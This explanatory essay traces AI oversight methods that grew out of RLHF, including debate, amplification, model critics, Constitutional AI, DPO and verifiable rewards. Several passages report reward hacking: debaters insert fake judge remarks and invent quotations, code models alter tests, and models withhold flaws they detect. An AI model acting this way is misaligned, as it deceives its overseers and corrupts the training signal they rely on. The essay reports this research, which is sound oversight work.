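*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Each system answers a question, they take turns making short statements, and the judge picks a winner. In one example, the systems, called Alice and Bob, debate where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Bali sounds better until Alice points out that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an express passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't have to think of the passport problem, because Alice raises it to try to win.

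The plan depends on the claim that, in a debate, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues illustrated this with the example of counting prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are up to about a million, which is too many for the judge to check. She must also say how many fall in each half of the range. If her total is wrong, her figure for at least one half is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, says which. Alice then splits that half in the same way, and they continue. After 20 rounds they are arguing about whether a single number is prime, which the judge can check.

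In theory, debate lets a limited judge settle very hard questions. If H is the judge's check and *q* the question, RLHF can find an answer *x* that passes H(q, x). In a debate with one reply, Alice needs to satisfy a stricter condition:

∃x ∀y H(q, x, y)

This means there is an answer *x* that the judge still accepts after any objection *y* Bob could raise. With enough turns, perfect debaters could settle any question in the class PSPACE, which contains the problems a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. But the proof assumes a judge who applies the check without mistakes.

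In the paper's only experiment, the judge was a program that had to recognise a handwritten digit from six pixels. Its accuracy rose from 59.4 to 88.9 percent when two competing agents chose the pixels. For debates in language, Irving and colleagues planned to save human time by training a model to predict the judge's verdicts, as in the 2017 work, which would make debate a form of RLHF with a better-informed judge.

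The second plan is iterated amplification, described in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018). A person splits a hard question into easier ones, gives each to a copy of the AI, and combines the answers. The AI then learns to give the combined answer by itself. With the improved copies, the person can answer harder questions, and the AI learns from those answers in turn.

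Christiano and colleagues tried this on five artificial tasks. One was to work out where a number ends up after the same shuffle of 64 numbers is repeated many times. To find its position after eight shuffles, the system can find its position after four, then work out where four more would move it. The system learned almost as quickly as one trained on correct answers. It needed tens of thousands of examples of how to split a question, while the system trained on answers needed tens of millions of solved questions. But a hand-written program did the splitting, so the experiments don't show whether people can split up real problems.

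Recursive reward modelling, the plan Leike proposed, is a version of amplification in which the person and their AI assistants produce a reward instead of an answer. In one example, a system writes research papers and an assistant checks whether the experiments were done properly. Leike and colleagues warned that if the assistants overlook some aspect of the work, the system may do anything with that aspect. They suggested training another assistant to look for omissions.

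*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), from the OpenAI team that Christiano had led, applied amplification to real language. A model summarised short passages, then summarised the summaries, until it had covered a whole book. People could judge each step without reading the book. The researchers decided in advance how to split the task. This suits books, which are difficult mainly because they are long, but it may not suit scientific arguments, where a flaw may not belong to any one part.

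### Criticism written by models

A simpler way to help human judges is to have a model point out the flaws in an answer. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to criticise summaries. People who read the criticism found flaws they would otherwise have missed, including flaws that other people had planted to mislead them. Larger models wrote more helpful criticism, although their own summaries were harder to criticise. However, the researchers' measurements suggested that even large models may be able to detect flaws that they do not mention.

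Two years later, OpenAI used RLHF to train models to criticize computer code, the clearest case of RLHF improving the human feedback on which it depends. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) reports that, for code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' criticism to criticism written by people 63 percent of the time. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that people had rated "flawless". They sometimes invented bugs, but a person working with a model caught about as many real bugs as the model alone and reported fewer imaginary ones.

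Criticism does not always help. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming and logic problems. Adding a critic raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 points in three of five pairings and had no effect in the other two. The score gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions. The critic helped when it was better than the judge at spotting wrong solutions and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of repeating them. This explanation is still tentative because there were only five pairings.

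Most of the improvement came from the judge accepting fewer wrong solutions, which matters because accepting a wrong solution during training rewards the mistake. Further rounds of argument after a single criticism brought no measurable improvement. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) extends the idea by training strong models on criticism from weaker ones, on the grounds that a critic may be useful even if it can't solve or judge the whole task.

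### Debate once the models were good enough

In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano admitted that he had underestimated the model size that debate would need by a factor of about 100. He had based his estimate on Curie, a mid-sized version of GPT-3. OpenAI did not publish Curie's size, but outsiders usually put it at about 7 billion parameters. If Christiano was measuring size in parameters, debate needed models with around 700 billion, four times as many as GPT-3.

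Even with larger models, the results were mixed. Debate helped judges when the debaters could see a text that the judges could not, but it helped much less reliably when they both had the same information. Most of these experiments measured whether a debate helped a judge reach the right verdict, and did not use the verdicts to train the debaters.

Google DeepMind researchers did use them in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). RLAIF stands for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. The task was competition mathematics, so the researchers could measure accuracy against known answers that they kept out of the training:

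1. **Answer.** A model in the role of Alice solves a problem.
2. **Criticise.** The same model, in the role of Bob, argues that the solution is wrong.
3. **Judge.** A weaker model reads both and gives eight separate verdicts. If six favour Alice, her reward is 0.75 and Bob's is 0.25.
4. **Train.** Reinforcement learning improves the model in both roles, while the judge stays the same.

Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. She began adding fake remarks from the judge or Bob, and by 30 percent of the way through training, about 90 percent of her solutions contained them. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy fell. With Bob, accuracy reached its peak and stayed there. That stability matters because developers who do not have the correct answers cannot tell when to stop training.

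Debate raised the peak only slightly, from 72.6 percent with the judge alone to 74.7 percent. The peak was 77.3 percent when the researchers trained on the correct answers, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points lost by relying on the judge, or about 45 percent.

Bob cheated too. In early tests he wrote longer and longer criticisms, which the judge found convincing, and soon won almost every time. Kenton and colleagues had to limit him to 150 words, though this may also keep him from explaining a subtle error. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations from Alice's solution. They think debaters will learn to fool the judge unless something restrains them. In another 2026 experiment, Wells and colleagues also trained debaters on mathematics and found that accuracy improved but the critic exploited the judge.

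Bob's tricks do limited damage because developers would keep only Alice's first answer when they release the model. However, mathematics has clear right answers. A judge may find it much harder to tell a bluff from a sound objection when the question is whether a policy is fair or a piece of research is worth doing.

The original plan was for people to judge the debates, and a recent study tested this. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on unfamiliar scientific and technological topics. The researchers arranged for about half the participants to start with a mistaken view of the topic. Participants chose between two statements, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 percent. When a single AI adviser argued for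 one of the statements, sometimes the false one, accuracy went from 51.3 to 48.8 percent, a change too small to be meaningful.

Debate evidently helped people correct mistaken beliefs, but they were still wrong very often, on questions where guessing would be right 50 percent of the time. Carro and colleagues also say the benefit carried over to related questions that the debate had not covered, but the rise in accuracy on those, from 50.6 to 58.4 percent, was not statistically significant. Results varied when weaker AI models were the judges. Debate improved GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9 to 90.4 percent, while Claude Sonnet 4's appeared to fall.

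### Constitutional AI

Of the methods that safety researchers built on RLHF, the one that reached products soonest was Anthropic's *Constitutional AI*. It replaces human judgements about harm with a model's judgements, which the researchers guide with about ten written principles:

1. **Start with a helpful model.** The researchers use ordinary RLHF to train a model for helpfulness alone.
2. **Ask for something harmful.** In one example, a user wants to break into a neighbour's wifi, and the model recommends an app.
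3. **Criticise and rewrite.** The researchers ask the model how its answer violates one of the principles, then ask for a better answer. The new one says that this would invade the neighbour's privacy. They repeat the step several times with principles chosen at random.
4. **Imitate.** They fine-tune a base model on the final answers.
5. **Compare.** The fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful request, and an AI model chooses the one that fits a principle better.
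6. **Reinforce.** They fit a reward model to these choices together with human comparisons for helpfulness, and run reinforcement learning against it.

The last two steps are RLHF with AI feedback replacing about half of the human feedback. The method also needs a helpful model trained with RLHF as its starting point. People therefore still defined helpfulness by choosing between responses, while for harmlessness they wrote only the principles and a few examples.

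Crowdworkers preferred the resulting assistant to assistants trained on human judgements of harm, and found it less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Part of this advantage came from the test, because the researchers told the crowdworkers to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers. Earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers, which taught the older assistants to give them. But the new assistant did explain its objections instead of avoiding the subject, as the researchers wanted.

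Written principles are also easier to inspect than tens of thousands of comparisons, which nobody can read and tell what a model will learn from them. Anyone can read ten principles and disagree with one. Anthropic acknowledged that it had chosen its principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that automating the judgements might make decisions harder to see.

Constitutional AI did less for the problem that debate was meant to solve. People can usually recognise a harmful answer, so using a model to do this mainly saves time and money and spares people from reading unpleasant material. The experiment does not show that a model can supervise work its developers cannot judge.

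By 2026 the short list had grown into *Claude's Constitution*, a detailed account of how Anthropic wants its models to behave. Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) write in it that the document plays a crucial role in training. According to Azar (2026), in *Anthropic Publishes New Claude AI Constitution*, it relies more on reasoning from principles than on rigid rules, but keeps some absolute limits, such as a ban on helping with biological weapons. *Claude's new constitution* (Anthropic, 2026) says the company uses the document at several stages of training. Claude uses it to write example conversations and to rank possible responses, and both can be used to train later versions. In InstructGPT, human labellers did the ranking.

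### Training on comparisons without a reward model

Other changes came from outside the safety teams. In 2023, researchers at Stanford University introduced direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without first fitting a reward model. It starts from the formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, which Ziegler and colleagues had used in 2019. Rearranging that formula gives the reward in terms of the policy:

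r(x, y) = β ln[π(y | x) / ρ(y | x)] + c(x)

As before, π is the model in training, ρ is the model it started as, and β sets the size of the penalty. The term c(x) is the same for every answer to a given prompt, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry model compares two answers. If people preferred answer *w* to answer *l*, the predicted chance of that choice is:

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−D)), where D = β ln[π(w | x) / ρ(w | x)] − β ln[π(l | x) / ρ(l | x)]

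Training minimizes −ln P. At the start the two models are identical, so D is 0 and P is 50 percent. If β is 0.1 and training makes the preferred answer ten times as likely and the other a tenth as likely, D becomes 0.1 × ln 100, or about 0.46, and P rises to 61 percent. This method needs no separate reward model because the language model also serves as one.

In *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) estimates that DPO achieves 80 percent or more of the final performance and is far simpler and cheaper. DPO was the dominant method for open models in 2024. But it leaves developers without a separate reward model to test, and they still need comparisons and face over-optimisation.

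### Rewards from answers a program can check

Verifiable rewards changed the recipe more, because they need neither a reward model nor human judgements during training. Lambert credits the Tülu 3 project with naming the approach in 2024 and the Chinese company DeepSeek with making it popular in 2025 through its model DeepSeek-R1.

DeepSeek first trained an experimental version, R1-Zero, directly from a base model, without supervised fine-tuning. The model wrote a group of answers to each problem, and a program rewarded the correct ones. Training then compared each answer with the rest of its group:

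advantage = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If 4 of 16 answers are correct and earn 1 point each, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer then has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong answer about −0.6, so training makes the correct answers more likely and the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 answers are correct, or all are wrong, the model learns nothing from the problem.

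R1-Zero's score on a difficult American mathematics competition rose from 15.6 to 71 percent. DeepSeek said it did not use a learned reward model, the central part of RLHF, for this training, partly because R1-Zero might exploit the reward model's errors over a long run. Safety researchers had already measured this problem, known as over-optimisation, in detail.

But R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages. For the finished R1, DeepSeek added supervised examples and a final round of reinforcement learning, which used reward models to make answers to general questions helpful and harmless. So even the best-known example of training with verifiable rewards relied on learned preferences where no program could check the answer.

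Verifiable rewards also allow much longer training. Lambert reports that reinforcement learning for Olmo 3.1, an open model with 32 billion parameters, took about 28 days on 224 graphics processors, and that the model was still improving when the run ended. That is nearly 6,300 processor-days, compared with about 320 for the larger summarisation model in 2020, and the newer processors are faster.

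An automated check is a hand-written reward, and models can exploit it like any other. A model that writes code can learn to alter the tests instead of fixing the program. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton worry that if training often rewards such tricks, a model may learn more generally that the ends justify the means. Even for code, they want some judgement of whether the result is maintainable and does what the user meant.

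### What human preferences still do in 2026

Companies still pay people to compare answers. Lambert's *Preference Data* describes contracts that run for about six weeks, with new data arriving weekly. A small contract costs around $500,000. Buyers want comparisons of answers from a recent version of their own model, because data from other models is less useful. They often discard much of the early data, which is collected while the labellers are learning the task.

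Many newer teams skip this and use AI feedback or someone else's reward model. Lambert says that much of the preference data in RLHF now comes from AI, and that human preferences are still used but are no longer the industry's main interest. Elasky and colleagues note that making AI judgements more reliable often means bringing back human experts to write marking criteria and select data.

The companies with the leading models disclose little about the balance between human and AI preference data. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the report published with the models in June 2026, has a section on crowd workers, as does its July card for Claude Opus 5. Its 2025 card for Claude Opus 4 listed choosing between responses as one of these workers' jobs. Anthropic describes Fable 5's training data as a mix that includes public and private datasets and synthetic data. It is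 reasonable to conclude that people still take part, but these documents don't show how many of the comparisons people make or what would happen without them. Lambert writes that the exact balance in the latest models is unknown, and that no open model has been released with both its full human preference data and the methods used to collect it.

Longer tasks make human comparisons harder to use. In 2017 a contractor needed three to five seconds to compare two clips. An AI agent's single attempt at a task can now run to millions of tokens. A person reading 250 words a minute would need about 50 hours to read one million tokens, which is roughly 750,000 words. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect AI models to judge such work, while people design the rules of the debate, audit the results and improve the method.

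### Whether the early start still matters

There is a good case that RLHF had a lasting influence on safety research. Constitutional AI, OpenAI's code critics and DeepMind's debates all train against a learned judgement of quality, even when the judge is a model rather than a person. Some of the people who developed RLHF also worked on these later projects. Leike co-wrote both of OpenAI's papers on critics, and Amodei and Tom Brown, who had worked on the 2017 experiments, co-wrote *Constitutional AI*. Natasha Jaques, whose work outside the safety teams was the source of the KL penalty, co-wrote the 2026 debate paper. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, Christiano argued that building RLHF would teach researchers how to put more complicated safety methods into practice, and these projects support his argument.

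It is less clear that training models for intended behaviour depended on safety researchers, because any company selling a chatbot has to decide how it should behave and train it accordingly. But publishing a long constitution and using it throughout training goes further than a product strictly needs, and Anthropic's safety concerns probably deserve some credit for that.

The other view is that research on capabilities got at least as much from RLHF as research on safety did. According to Lambert, training with verifiable rewards uses the same RL algorithms on language models as RLHF, but replaces the reward model with a check that the answer is correct. Experience with RLHF therefore helped researchers use verifiable rewards. However, DeepSeek had no connection with the teams that developed RLHF, and rewarding a program for correct answers is an older and more obvious idea than learning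 a reward from people. Even without RLHF, developers would probably have trained language models with verifiable rewards, though perhaps somewhat later.

Meanwhile, work on supervising harder tasks fell behind. Debate was proposed eight years before Kenton and colleagues found evidence that training with it reduces reward hacking by a model with an AI judge. By then, verifiable rewards had been improving commercial models for about two years. *Debate with Self-Play Best-of-N Optimization* warns that on questions that are hard to check, models may become more convincing faster than they become more accurate.

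The delay was partly because the early models were too weak, and partly because RLHF worked better than some safety researchers had expected. In 2019 it seemed plausible that a model would need something like debate before it could reliably do what users meant and handle ethical dilemmas sensibly. Ordinary RLHF was enough for much of this at the level of GPT-4, so developers had little immediate need for the more complicated methods.

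That need is growing as AI agents take on work that nobody has time to read. The debate researchers want to move on to tasks without known answers, and suggest measuring success with a more powerful AI judge that takes no part in the training. This would show whether debate brings a weaker judge's judgments closer to those of a stronger one, but somebody would still have to check whether the stronger judge was right.
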